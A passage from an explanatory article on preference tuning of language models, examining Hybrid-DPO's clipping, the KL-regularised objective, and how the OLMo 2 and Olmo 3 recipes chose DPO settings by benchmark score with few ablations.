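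A developer may still prefer the 64% policy. The RLHF objective is only as good as its reference and its β, and few developers would defend a low probability caused by a response's length. With one-sided labels and a single pass over the data, there is also no finite optimum to preserve, and the gradient weights mainly determine which pairs get the most training. Hybrid-DPO trains more on pairs the reference ranks wrongly, which is reasonable if the labels are reliable. If a label is wrong and the reference is right, the method amplifies the error, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

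On the GSM8K mathematics test, the full method scored between 1.0 and 5.0 points below DPO for three of the four starting models, though its average over six tests was higher than DPO's for three of the four. The controlled test does not show whether clipping helps because it corrects particular pairs or because it lets the model move further from its reference. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the reference, or one that clips the same number of randomly chosen pairs, would distinguish these explanations.

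### What a successful recipe leaves untested

Developers mostly choose settings by benchmark score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trying five DPO learning rates and keeping the best. The Olmo 3 developers tuned the learning rate and dataset size but kept β at 5. They also used "vibe tests", informal judgements of sample answers. A setting chosen this way may work for reasons unrelated to the KL-regularised objective, and the result does not show how close the model came to the objective's optimum.

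Recipes seldom include ablations, which change one component at a time. Olmo 3's comparison of preference data is an exception, but it varies the source and selection of responses, not the reference model, β or length normalisation. It therefore can't show whether a fixed reference mattered, or whether a summed loss with a suitable β would have done as well.

Developers may also judge preference tuning by how it affects later training. Limiting response length during DPO lowered Olmo 3 Instruct's mathematics scores, but the developers report that the model trained with this limit performed better after reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 Think, they found that starting reinforcement learning from the DPO model was at least as good as starting from the supervised model on every evaluation they tracked. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is not necessarily the best starting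 point for further training.
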